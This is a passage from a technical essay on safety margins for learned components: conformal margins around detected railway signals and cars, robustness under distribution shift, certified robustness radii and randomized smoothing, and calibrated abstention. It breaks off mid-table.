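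The guarantee is an average over both new cases and the choice of calibration data, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of growths in the gut, with the aim that the model would miss at most 10% of a growth's pixels on average. Over 1,000 random divisions of the data into calibration and test images, it missed an average of 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. A hospital has only one calibration set, and with that set the model could easily miss 11%.

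The average over cases can also hide a group of cases with a dangerously high error rate. A car that misses 0.5% of pedestrians by day and 10.5% at night meets a 1% target if 95% of its cases occur by day. For an owner who works night shifts, the relevant rate is 10.5%.

Distribution shift breaks exchangeability. If developers know how the mix of cases will change, they can reweight the calibration data. For example, if half of a car's cases will be at night instead of 5%, each night case gets a weight of 10 and each daytime case about 0.53. Reweighting does not help with snow if the calibration data contain no snow. For arbitrary shifts, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss exceeds the target by at most B times the sum of the distances between each calibration case's distribution and the new case's. With 999 cases, a distance of 0.001 for each raises the bound from 0.01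 to 1.009, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1. If the calibration cases are independent draws from one distribution, the distance counts only once and the bound is 0.011. But a developer who has not seen the new conditions does not know the distance.

### Larger boxes around railway signals

An object detector usually reports each object as a rectangle, called a bounding box, with a confidence score. If the box is too small, part of the object lies outside it, and the rest of the system may treat that part as empty space. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) therefore calls a pedestrian detection safe only if the predicted box contains the entire box that a human annotator drew. Enlarging every predicted box makes containment more likely.

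Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023) tried this on video from the front of French trains in *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals*. High-speed lines show signals inside the cab, but that equipment is too expensive for the whole network, so drivers on secondary lines still have to watch for lights beside the track, which a camera system could help them do. The researchers marked every visible signal by hand in 1,395 images from 25 lines and chose a detector called DiffusionDet after comparing several. They set the margins on 700 images and tested them on 395 others.

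For each signal the detector found in the calibration images, they measured how far the true box stuck out beyond the predicted one on each side. They wanted to enclose 90% of detected signals completely. A box fails if any side falls short, so they divided the permitted 10% failure rate equally among the four sides and chose a margin for each that was too small at most 2.5% of the time.

They enlarged the boxes either by a fixed number of pixels (an additive margin) or by a fraction of the box's own width or height (a multiplicative margin). Structural engineers use the same reasoning to choose between a safety margin and a safety factor. Five extra pixels make little difference to a nearby signal 100 pixels tall, but they are half the height of a distant one 10 pixels tall. A percentage adds more pixels to the nearby signal than to the distant one. The researchers cite earlier work on pedestrians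 in which fixed margins were preferred because proportional ones became too large to be useful at close range.

Before the correction, the predicted box enclosed the whole signal in 10.6% of detections. Additive margins raised this to 92.1% and multiplicative margins to 89.4%. The guarantee is an average over many repetitions, so the second result does not contradict it by falling 0.6 points short of 90%. The multiplicative margins added 22% of the width on the left, 21% on the right, 37% of the height at the top and 21% at the bottom. This made the boxes 1.43 times as wide and 1.58 times as high, so their area was 2.26 times as large.

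These figures do not cover signals that the detector missed. Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, accounted for those in a larger experiment with 3,414 images from 41 lines. They compared three detectors as supplied and trained two of them further on railway images. They replaced the four separate margins with one based on the side with the largest error, which avoided some unnecessary growth. They then used conformal risk control to set a different margin, large enough to enclose on average 90% of all signals in an image, detected or not.

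The table gives their results for additive margins. Growth is the average factor by which a box's linear size increases, so a growth of 1.53 makes the area about 2.3 times as large.

| Detector | Growth to cover detected signals | Detected signals covered | Growth to cover all signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5m | 1.35 | 93% | no margin is enough |
| DETR | 1.81 | 99% | no margin is enough |
| DiffusionDet | 1.53 | 92% | 3.22 |
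| YOLOv5m, trained further | 1.33 | 94% | 13.06 |
| DETR, trained further | 1.61 | 95% | 3.36 |

YOLOv5m needs the least enlargement for the signals it detects, because it draws few boxes and draws them accurately. Once missed signals count, the version with further training needs boxes 13 times as large, so a signal 20 pixels wide would get a box 260 pixels wide, a fifth of the whole image. The version without further training cannot reach the target at all, because it draws no box on too many images, leaving nothing to enlarge. The researchers conclude that the method is no substitute for careful training.

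The result also depends heavily on the definition of failure. For DiffusionDet, requiring the boxes to cover 90% of the signals' area instead of enclosing 90% of the signals reduced the growth from 3.22 to 1.56. An older criterion, which required three quarters of the signals to be fully enclosed in 90% of images, raised it to 9.83, and the researchers considered those boxes unusable. The growth can be this large because one distant signal without its own box can require a huge margin on every other box.

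### A worst-case margin for cars

Schuster, Seferis and colleagues (2022), in *Unaligned but Safe*, calculated how large a margin could ever need to be, without relying on a sample of errors. They start from a standard measure of overlap, the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area that the two cover together. If this overlap is always at least α, enlarging the predicted box about its centre by a factor of

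(2 − α) / α

is always enough to enclose the true box. With an overlap of at least 0.5, the factor is 3.

Suppose, as a worst case, that a car is 4 metres wide as the camera sees it, and the detector's box has the right height but covers only the left 2 metres, giving an overlap of 0.5. The box's centre is 1 metre from the car's left edge and 3 metres from its right edge, so to cover the whole car the box has to reach 3 metres from its centre instead of 1. Since it grows on both sides, it also takes in 2 metres of empty road on the left.

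Errors this bad are rare. The researchers trained a detector on simulated street scenes and measured the factor by which each car's box would have needed to be widened. Among boxes with an overlap of at least 0.5, the average factor was 1.075 and the largest was 2.26. The standard deviation was 0.118, so an engineer who assumed a normal distribution and allowed six standard deviations would have chosen 1.78 and expected about one failure in a billion. But the largest factor was ten standard deviations above the average, in a training set of fewer than a thousand images. The normal distribution underestimated the frequency of large errors, a danger that Hansson described for structures. The factor of 3 avoids this problem, but it depends on the overlap never falling below 0.5, and a missed object has an overlap of zero.

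The car's motion planner, the software that chooses its path, usually keeps a buffer around obstacles. Schuster and colleagues subtract this buffer from the enlargement so that the two don't add up, as margins from different design teams tend to do. With a buffer of half a metre on each side, the factor for the widest possible view of a car falls only from 3 to 2.87. If the overlap were always at least 0.9, a buffer of 0.82 metres would make any enlargement unnecessary. Improving the detector therefore saves far more space here than increasing the planner's buffer.

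### When conditions change

Two of the railway researchers later worked on object detection in general and tried to make the guarantee cover missed objects from the start. In *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) first set the confidence threshold so that the detector keeps enough boxes, then set the margins around those boxes. They still assume that calibration and test images come from the same distribution.

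When Taylor and colleagues repeated part of that work on the same collection of everyday photographs, the boxes needed much less enlargement. In one configuration the growth was 1.24, compared with 4.54 in the original study. Taylor and colleagues think the likely cause is a fault in the published code, which misplaced boxes when it processed several images of different sizes together. Yet the original study had met its 5% target for errors in the boxes' position. If the diagnosis is right, the procedure had measured the effect of an unknown programming error and enlarged the boxes enough to cover it. This counts in the method's favour, because structural safety factors are supposed to compensate for human error, among other things. But it worked only because the fault also affected the calibration images. If the developers had calibrated on single images and then run the system on batches,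 the margins would have been far too small.

Weather is a more familiar kind of shift. Taylor and colleagues set a confidence threshold so that their detector would miss at most 20% of the objects in an image on average. A threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% at night. Separate thresholds for night-time conditions brought the miss rate back to 20% but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, too many for a car to brake for, so the reserve is unusable in practice. False alarms were less frequent on a set of bad-weather photographs. One threshold for all weather missed 25% of objects in fog, while separate thresholds met the target in fog, rain, sand and snow with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. Using separate thresholds requires the car to identify the weather, and the researchers could not reliably detect fog from the camera alone.

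Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested thresholds on lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Their system combines four separately trained networks and rejects a detected car when the networks disagree too much about its position or are not confident enough that it exists. The target limits the share of accepted detections that are wrong. A threshold that kept this share at 9% in clear weather let it rise to 17% in rain. Checking only how well the confidence measure separated right detections from wrong ones would have missed the problem, because the separation was as good as before, but 42% of detections were wrong before any were rejected, compared with 33% in clear weather.

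A stricter limit of 1% still held under some changes of condition, but the thresholds that met it passed at most 29% of the correctly detected cars to the motion planner. Patel and Jung also warn that frames from one recording resemble each other too much to count as independent evidence. By their formula, showing that a threshold meets a 1% limit takes at least 299 independent recordings to set the threshold and 368 more to test it, with no wrong acceptances. They had 9 to 12 recordings of rain for each purpose. Counted by recording, their data could not settle whether any threshold met the 1% limit.

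Other recent work runs into the same difficulty. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) counts how many badly placed boxes are corrected by enlarging them, and finds noticeably fewer on a dataset unlike the detector's training data. For robots that move among people, the margin can be a distance in metres. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) describes a robot that adjusts its safety margin as it moves. The robot fell just short of its 99% target, and the researchers expect it to do worse under distribution shift. *When Environments Shift* (2026) proposes a version of conformal prediction that allows for a shift in how other people or vehicles move.

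The most direct remedy is to add slack to the calibrated threshold, much as a toxicologist adds another divisor. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) analyses a fixed amount of slack for models that answer with a set of possible labels, and uses the result to motivate its own adjustment. The paper's final method reduced the loss of coverage under shift on standard image collections, but it produced larger sets of labels. The slack a system needs still depends on how large a shift the developer expects.

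### When caution is also dangerous

Every method so far needs a safe direction in which to adjust the output. Taylor and colleagues treat a missed object as the worse error, so they accept more detections. Patel and Jung's target concerns detections of cars that do not exist, which could make a vehicle brake or swerve needlessly, so they accept fewer. Moving a single threshold cannot reduce both kinds of error at once.

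Hard braking in traffic shows the conflict. On an empty road, a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a miss has a loss of 99, so the threshold is 0.01. With a lorry close behind, needless braking might have a loss of 33, and the same formula gives 33/132, or 0.25. That threshold is correct as long as the losses are right. If the developer lowers it to 0.05 for extra safety, the car will brake at a true probability of 0.1, where braking has an expected loss of 29.7 and driving on has one of 9.9. Doubt about the pedestrian score is a reason to lower the threshold, but doubt about the distance to the lorry is a reason to raise it.

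Conformal risk control requires a loss that never rises with caution, and the total harm from braking does not behave like that. These invented figures give the share of encounters that end in harm:

| Threshold | From failing to brake | From needless braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.0% | 0.2% | 3.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.001 | 0.2% | 4.0% | 4.2% |

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the guarantee can fail completely for losses of this general type, with the expected loss arbitrarily close to the maximum whatever the target. This cannot happen with a loss that only falls. But when losses go up and down, a procedure that can search through enough settings will eventually find one that did well on the calibration cases by luck that does not carry over to the new case.

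Their repair assigns each setting the worst loss that occurs at that setting or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee but can make the method useless. In the table, the threshold of 0.01 would count as causing harm in at least 4.2% of encounters, because the more cautious threshold of 0.001 does. A developer with a target of 2% would find no acceptable setting, although 0.01 meets the target comfortably. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with a milder repair that applies the same idea to the average loss instead of to each case. The milder repair assigns lower losses, but Angelopoulos and colleagues could prove its guarantee only in the limit of infinite data.

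*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that having a loss that only falls is useful because it makes the choice of setting stable, meaning that one additional case hardly affects the result. A procedure that is stable for some other reason can therefore have a guarantee too. This lets a developer look for the best compromise between two dangers and bound the harm at that point, but there is still no direction in which moving the setting adds reserve.

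Enlarged outputs have the same problem in a milder form. *USC* (2022), a study of three-dimensional detection for cars, defines the safe direction as never placing an object farther away than it is. That helps to prevent a collision with the object ahead, but a car that underestimates every distance will also brake earlier and harder, which can endanger the vehicle behind. A larger box around a parked van can block the only free lane. A larger box around a railway signal can include the signal for the next track, so the component that reads the colour may report the wrong colour.

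Often the best response is to make precautions less disruptive. The National Academies recommend that a car unable to identify an object 100 metres ahead slow down and approach, since a closer view may identify it. At night, the car could also turn up its headlights. If slowing down early carries a penalty of 0.1 instead of 1 and prevents the same collision, the threshold falls from 0.01 to about 0.001. The car can then react to much weaker evidence without braking hard in front of anyone. This works only if the detector picks up the object while there is still time to slow down gently.

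### How the device meets the five conditions

Enlarged boxes meet the condition that demand and capacity share a unit better than most changes one can make to a neural network. The demand is how far the true box extends beyond the predicted one, the capacity is the margin, and both are measured in pixels or metres. A lowered threshold also has a unit of a kind, a ratio of probabilities, so a network that understates a probability threefold uses up part of a fivefold reserve. But the understatement has no natural limit, as the score of 0.0001 showed.

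For objects that the detector finds, developers can also bound the point of failure. Schuster and colleagues prove a bound, assuming a minimum overlap between the predicted and true boxes, and Andéol and colleagues derive a statistical one, assuming exchangeable images. Neither method can bound the error for an object that the detector misses. If the only failure is leaving part of an object uncovered, more reserve means fewer failures, because a larger box covers everything that the smaller one did. If needless braking also counts as a failure, adding reserve reduces failures only up to a point.

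Demand is mostly independent of the margin, since the network makes its error before anyone adds the margin. But people can undo this independence by reacting to the margin. A planning team that sees enlarged boxes may cut its own buffer, and a driver who gets too many false alarms may switch the system off.

The device does worst on the last condition, that the reserve measured in testing is still there in use. With its threshold unchanged, a detector that was allowed to miss 20% of objects missed as many as 36% at night. Developers can restore the target only for conditions that they have data on and that the car can recognise. A detector has a safety margin that a structural engineer would recognise when it has found a signal in conditions like those of its calibration images, but it has no margin for a signal it has missed.

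## Certified robustness radii

A certified radius is a distance around a single input within which the model's answer provably cannot change. If a sign reader labels a photograph "stop" with a certified radius of 0.5, every image within 0.5 of that photograph gets the same label, including images nobody has tried. This guarantee rests on a proof, unlike the margins around the railway signals, which rest on statistics from calibration images.

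Researchers developed these proofs in response to adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model fail. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) treats these examples as the worst case of ordinary noise and points out that the mathematics does not require an attacker. The demand is then the size of the disturbance, whether it comes from a camera sensor or a vandal's sticker, and the capacity is the distance to the nearest image that gets a different answer. A certified radius, which looks more like a structural margin than any other candidate does, is a lower bound on that capacity, just as 25 kilonewtons is a lower bound on the strength of a rope that has held a 25-kilonewton weight.

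The distance between two images is usually Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) explains that a distance of 1 is enough to change one pixel by all 255 steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. Some researchers instead measure distance by the largest change to any single pixel.

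### Other margins, and robustness under attack

A support vector machine, an older type of classifier, also has a "margin". It separates two classes of training examples with the boundary that leaves the widest gap, and the margin is the distance from that boundary to the nearest examples. The margin is a single number for the whole training set, and a new photograph can fall much closer to the boundary than any training example did. If the boundary is flat, though, the new photograph's distance from it is easy to calculate. That distance is the exact certified radius, and no smaller change to the photograph can alter the answer.

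With neural networks, "margin" often means the gap between the highest score and the next highest. To convert this gap into a distance, one must also know how fast the scores can change. Brau and colleagues plotted the gap around one small photograph. In an ordinary network, it was 10.2 at the photograph and fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. Another network, built for certification, had a far smaller gap but a certified radius of 0.24.

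Many papers measure robustness by attacking the network with a program that searches for a small change to the input that flips the answer. If it finds one at a distance of 0.3, the true capacity is at most 0.3. If it finds none, the capacity is still unknown, because a better search might succeed. Cohen and colleagues note that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed to work. Brau and colleagues put the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, at 74%, after training on 300 million generated images. Better attacks on the same network can only lower that figure, but they don't affect a valid certificate.

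### The Lipschitz certificate

Suppose the sign reader's score for "stop" is 2 higher than its score for "yield", and this gap can change by at most 4 per unit of distance. A disturbance has to close the gap to change the answer, so it must cover a distance of at least 2/4, or 0.5. If the largest expected disturbance is 0.25, the safety factor is 2 and the safety margin is 0.25.

The limit on the rate of change is called a Lipschitz constant, L, and in general

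certified radius = score gap / L

Here L has to be a limit on how much the gap between the leading score and its rival can change per unit change in the input. If 4 is instead the limit for the whole list of scores, the radius is only 2/(4√2), or about 0.35, because the leading score can fall while its rival rises. With more than two classes, the certified radius is the smallest of the radii calculated for each rival.

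A small L is hard to find. Each layer has a largest factor by which it can stretch the difference between two inputs, and multiplying these factors gives a valid L for the whole network. But this product is about a million for the 20 doubling layers mentioned earlier, so a score gap of 2 certifies a radius of only 0.000002. The true capacity may be far greater, since the layers rarely all stretch in the same direction.

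Researchers therefore build networks whose layers cannot stretch distances, for instance by restricting the weights to rotations and reflections. L is then at most 1 for the whole list of scores, so a certificate takes no more computation than running the network once. Researchers also train the network to produce wide score gaps, because otherwise the certified radii would be correct but close to zero.

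The proof assumes exact numbers, but the program that issues the certificates rounds them and may contain mistakes. Brau and colleagues describe serious flaws found in a check of the published code for one such method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that radius for a larger share of the set. A common way of estimating how much a layer can stretch a difference approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the radius too large. Hansson's doubt about whether a calculation can allow for its own errors applies here too.

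### Exact verification

An exact verifier takes a network, an input and a radius, and either proves that the network's answer is constant within the radius or produces a counterexample. Repeating this with different radii would find the true capacity to any desired precision, much as an engineer can find a rope's strength by pulling it until it snaps.

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) uses a small example to show why verification is hard. Two inputs, a and b, each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes a + b and a − b, and the next adds the two results. The output is 2a, which lies between −2 and 2. A verifier that tracks only the range of each number computes a range of −2 to 2 for both a + b and a − b, and therefore a range of −4 to 4 for their sum. These overestimates grow with depth. Better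 methods track how the numbers depend on each other. If the result is still too loose, they split the problem into cases, such as a particular unit being on or off. At worst, the number of cases doubles with every unit.

In 2019, according to Cohen and colleagues, no exact method had worked on networks larger than about 100,000 units. Vorobyov and Ilyushin have since obtained a complete proof for an image classifier similar in design to ResNet-18, a standard network of modest size. An annual competition for verifiers includes a set of tests on a network with 138 million weights, described by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. But some of those tests let only one pixel change, which leaves far less to check than a change to the whole image. The competition also includes transformers, the type of network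 behind current language models, but these are image classifiers with two or three layers that label about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The organisers of the tests had to shrink them to make verification feasible.

Rounding is a problem here as well. In earlier years the competition accepted counterexamples that broke the rules by a tiny amount, so one tool could prove a property while another "disproved" it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the permitted range. If only the output misses, by at most 0.0001, the counterexample still earns full points but does not count against a tool that claims a proof. Contradictory answers can therefore still both score, and results extremely close to the boundary can depend on the details of the arithmetic.

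### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues avoided the problem of analysing a large network by changing what they certify. They add random noise to many copies of an image, let the network classify each copy, and take the most common answer. The certificate applies to this vote, so the network itself can be of any size or design. Others had proposed the technique before them, but with looser guarantees. It works as follows:

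1. Choose a noise level σ, the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel value.
2. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and note the most common answer.
3. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often that answer comes up.
4. From the count, calculate a lower bound p on the true probability of that answer. The chance that the bound is wrong is at most 0.1%.
5. If p is above one half, report the answer with its radius. Otherwise, report no answer.

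The general formula for the radius is

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

where pA is a lower bound on the probability of the top answer, pB is an upper bound on the probability of any other answer, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Since pB can be at most 1 − pA, the procedure uses the simpler form R = σ × Φ⁻¹(pA).

If σ is 0.5 and pA is at least 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.99), which is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. The noisy copies form a cloud centred on the image, and at most 1% of the cloud gets another answer. A disturbance that moves the image moves the cloud with it, and the vote changes only if half of the cloud ends up among the other answers. In the worst case, the other answers lie behind a flat boundary perpendicular to the movement. A boundary that cuts off 1% of the cloud is 2.33 standard deviations from the cloud's centre,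 so the centre has to move about 1.16 to reach it. The radius divided by σ is a number of standard deviations, like the reliability index.

Cohen and colleagues prove that these probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. Brau and colleagues add that smoothing is a Lipschitz method. If the score is Φ⁻¹ of the vote's probability, averaging over the noise limits the score's rate of change to 1/σ. In the example, the score is 2.33 above its break-even point of zero and changes at a rate of at most 2, so the radius is again 1.16.

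The number of copies limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 get the same answer, the true probability could be slightly below 1. The lower bound is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, which corresponds to 3.8 standard deviations. With σ at 0.5, no image can have a certified radius above 1.9, even if the network gives the same answer to every possible image. Ten times as many copies would raise the cap only from 3.8σ to about 4.3σ. The same arithmetic applies in toxicology, where a test in which all ten rats stay healthy is still consistent with an illness rate of 26%.

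A more serious drawback is the computing time. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time needed to certify 50,000 images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, at more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. It proposes training a second network to predict the outcome of the vote and calibrating the predictions with conformal methods. This is faster, but the radius then depends on a statistical guarantee as well as on the theorem.

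Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, also object that a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high for security-critical uses. This seems the weaker objection, because reducing the chance to one in a million while keeping the same cap takes only twice as many copies.

### How much accuracy a radius costs

The standard measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images that a model both classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. LipNeXt is a Lipschitz network with up to 2 billion weights, far larger than earlier networks of its kind. The table gives its best results at the three radii that researchers usually report for such networks, 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255.

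| Test images | Accuracy with no disturbance | Radius 0.14 | Radius 0.28 | Radius 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – |

The best networks without certificates classify about 90% of ImageNet images correctly, while the certified network from Hu and colleagues classifies 57% correctly, so most of the loss in accuracy is already present on undisturbed images. When they trained the network for a larger radius of 1, its accuracy on undisturbed images fell to 41%, and its certified accuracy at that radius was 22.4%.

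Smoothing did better in 2019, when Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of 500 ImageNet photographs at a radius of 1, with an ordinary accuracy of 57%. They certified 49% at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3. The share falls because a higher noise level, σ, allows a larger radius but hides more of the picture. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) eases this trade-off by choosing a noise level for each image. Its proof requires that level to stay constant throughout the certified region.

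*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a much larger gain, with distance measured as the sum of the changes to all the pixels. On CIFAR-10, the new method fell only from 86.1% at a radius of 0.5 to 81.0% at 3, while the best earlier method in its comparison fell from 69.8% to 29.2%. But the new method calculates the effect of the noise on a simplified, locally linear version of the network. The resulting radius is proven for the real network only if the error of the simplification is also bounded, so these figures are not directly comparable with the others.

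The National Academies wrote in 2025 that certification methods do not scale to large networks and cover only highly restrictive kinds of change. A Lipschitz network with 2 billion weights weakens the criticism about scale, though its accuracy is still low. Certification methods still cover only highly restrictive kinds of change.

### Certificates for text

Language models are harder to certify, partly because of attention, the operation by which a transformer weighs each part of a text against the others. Attention multiplies the input by itself, so there is no limit on how fast its output can change as the input changes, much as the curve x² keeps getting steeper. Brau and colleagues describe modified forms of attention that limit this rate, but they know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of image networks.

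The other reason is that there is no agreed distance between texts. One option is the Levenshtein distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Brau and colleagues report that researchers have used it to certify text classifiers in a single run, with a radius measured in edits. But this distance doesn't track meaning, since "hire" is one edit from "fire" and "begin" is five edits from "start". A certificate that covers a few typing errors can therefore also cover a reversal of meaning. For a model that writes whole paragraphs, someone would also have to define which changes to the output count as a different answer.

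### What the radius leaves out

A certificate covers only the surroundings of one input. The most important inputs are those the model has not yet received, but a car using a Lipschitz network can calculate a new radius for every frame. If a frame has a certified radius of 0.5 and sensor noise has shifted it by at most 0.25, the noiseless frame also lies within the radius, and the network would have given it the same answer. To know as much about a rope, an engineer would have to inspect it before every lift. But certified accuracy, like any other test result, may be much lower in snow.

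The certified answer can also be wrong. Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate shows that an answer is stable, whether or not it is correct. Certified accuracy excludes wrong answers, but only because the test images are labelled, and the car has no labels for the images it sees. If the model places an unfamiliar animal far on the "dog" side of the boundary, the certificate proves that small changes to the image will not stop the model from calling it a dog. A large radius does not indicate this error, so other safeguards have to catch it.

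Pixel distance is a poor guide to how much a scene has changed. An ImageNet photograph at the usual size contains 150,528 pixel values. Brightening each by a single step of 1/255 moves the photograph a Euclidean distance of 1.5, more than the radius of 1 in the results above. A person would not notice the difference, and most networks would probably give the same answer, but the certificate does not cover it. Measuring distance by the largest change to any pixel value does not help much. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), researchers get some of the best certificates for that measure by converting Euclidean ones. For an image of this size, the conversion divides the radius by 388, so a radius of 1.16 becomes less than one brightness step, which is far smaller than the change fog makes to a picture.

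Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, give an example of the opposite mismatch. They replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, which moved the image a distance of 19, while random noise of the same size was barely visible. They also prove that finding a distance that always agrees with human judgement is as hard as solving the classification task. If every image of a goldfinch were closer to other goldfinches than to anything else, a program could classify any photograph perfectly by copying the label of the nearest example.

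A perfect distance isn't always necessary, since some networks take physical measurements as inputs. One test in the competition that Ladner and colleagues describe uses a network that predicts how long an aircraft part will last. The test checks whether the prediction stays within bounds when some sensor readings are off by between 5% and 40%. Another test involves a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. A second network generates the camera image from the aircraft's position and heading, so the verifier can work with those two quantities, plus two more that represent changes in the surroundings. An engineer can interpret a radius in such units, although in the taxiing case the proof covers generated images, not real ones.

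### When a larger radius causes errors

A radius can also be too large if the distance measure does not match meaning. Tramèr and colleagues showed this with a network that classifies handwritten digits. Other researchers had proved that it would classify at least 87% of the test digits correctly even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A change of that size can turn black into 0.4 and white into 0.6, which leaves little of the original digit.

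For each of 100 test digits, Tramèr and colleagues found the most similar image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations. They used that image to alter the original within the limit of 0.4, then asked people what they saw. For 37 of the 100 altered images, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit. The network still gave the original label to 96% of the images, but it agreed with the people on only 63%. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, and the network agreed with the people on 12% of those. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the original label even for images that people saw as a different digit.

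More robust networks did worse on this test. Among the automatically altered images that people saw as a new digit, a network with no defence agreed with them on 51%, while one of the most robust networks agreed on 8%. Training for a larger radius made the problem worse, and it was already noticeable at radii below 0.1. Ordinary tests do not reveal this problem because the test digits are clean and centred. For example, the number of bright pixels predicts an 8 fairly well in that collection and survives a lot of noise, so a network can rely on it and still score highly.

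For each image there is a smallest change that alters the right answer. If the certified radius is larger than that change, the network must be wrong somewhere within the radius. If the radius is smaller, the network may still fail on harmless changes just outside it. The best radius therefore differs from image to image, and when the distance measure reflects changes in meaning poorly, no radius prevents both kinds of error.

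Tramèr and colleagues partly fixed the problem by training networks on shifted and rotated digits. Their labels then matched people's more often, but networks trained for large radii still did worse than the undefended one. The other remedy is to keep the radius small. Tramèr and colleagues expected the problem to reach photographs once networks for them became strongly robust. The certified results of 2026 are still well short of that. The certified radius on ImageNet is 1, while the change that replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple had a distance of 19. The danger is remote for large photographs at present only because their certified radii are so small.

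### A verdict on the five conditions

Certified radii meet the first two conditions better than enlarged boxes or lowered thresholds do. Demand and capacity are both distances, and a theorem bounds the point of failure without assuming anything about how the data were collected. Smoothing adds a small, known chance of error, and faulty code can undermine any method. But someone still has to specify the demand. The factor of 2 in the first example came from assuming a disturbance of at most 0.25. That figure may be easy to justify for sensor noise, but there is no comparable figure for a sign half covered in snow.

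The third condition, that more reserve means fewer failures, holds only up to a point. For a given network, an image with a larger radius withstands more disturbance. But training a network for larger radii makes it less accurate on undisturbed images. A radius larger than the smallest change that alters the right answer also guarantees mistakes.

The fourth condition holds for sensor noise, which does not grow in response to a network becoming more robust, but it does not hold for attackers who adapt. The fifth condition holds in an unusual way, because the radius measured in testing may no longer exist in use, but a Lipschitz network can recompute it for each input.

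An engineer could therefore give an aircraft sensor network a safety factor against errors in its readings, and it would mean much the same as a rope's safety factor. For a camera, the factor would cover little more than faint noise. There is not yet a unit for stating a language model's safety factor.

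## Calibrated confidence and abstention

A learned component can also abstain, which means giving no answer or passing the case to a person when its confidence falls below a threshold set by the developer. Confidence here is a stated probability that the answer is right. Most classifiers return a score that serves as one, and language models can state one in words. Abstention needs no measure of distance between inputs, so language models can use it too.

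Abstention relies on calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. If a model is calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Testers measure miscalibration by grouping a model's answers by confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error. A model that is right 70% of the time at 80% confidence and 85% of the time at 95% confidence has an error of 0.10.

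Besides having a low calibration error, a model's confidence has to be higher, on the whole, for right answers than for wrong ones. A model that gets 76% of questions right could report 76% confidence every time and have a calibration error of zero, but any confidence threshold would then accept either all of its answers or none.

### Chow's rule

Let an error cost 1, a right answer 0 and an abstention d. If the answer is right with probability p, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p. It is therefore the cheaper choice when

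p > 1 − d

If abstaining is a tenth as bad as making an error, the system should answer only when its confidence is at least 0.9. Ortiz (2026) credits this rule to a 1970 paper by Chow in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*. The arithmetic is the same as for the cost-based braking threshold.

A higher bar lowers coverage, the share of cases that the system answers, but it should also lower selective risk, the error rate among the answered cases. The table shows this trade-off for 1,000 invented questions. A model answers 300 of them with a confidence of 0.99, 200 with 0.95, 200 with 0.85, 200 with 0.70 and 100 with 0.50. The penalty is 10 for an error and 1 for an abstention. The overconfident model has the same confidence levels, but its answers at those levels are right 90%, 85%, 75%, 60% and 45% of the time.

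| Bar | Coverage | Risk, calibrated | Cost, calibrated | Risk, overconfident | Cost, overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 15.3% | 1,530 | 24.5% | 2,450 |
| 0.6 | 90% | 11.4% | 1,130 | 21.1% | 2,000 |
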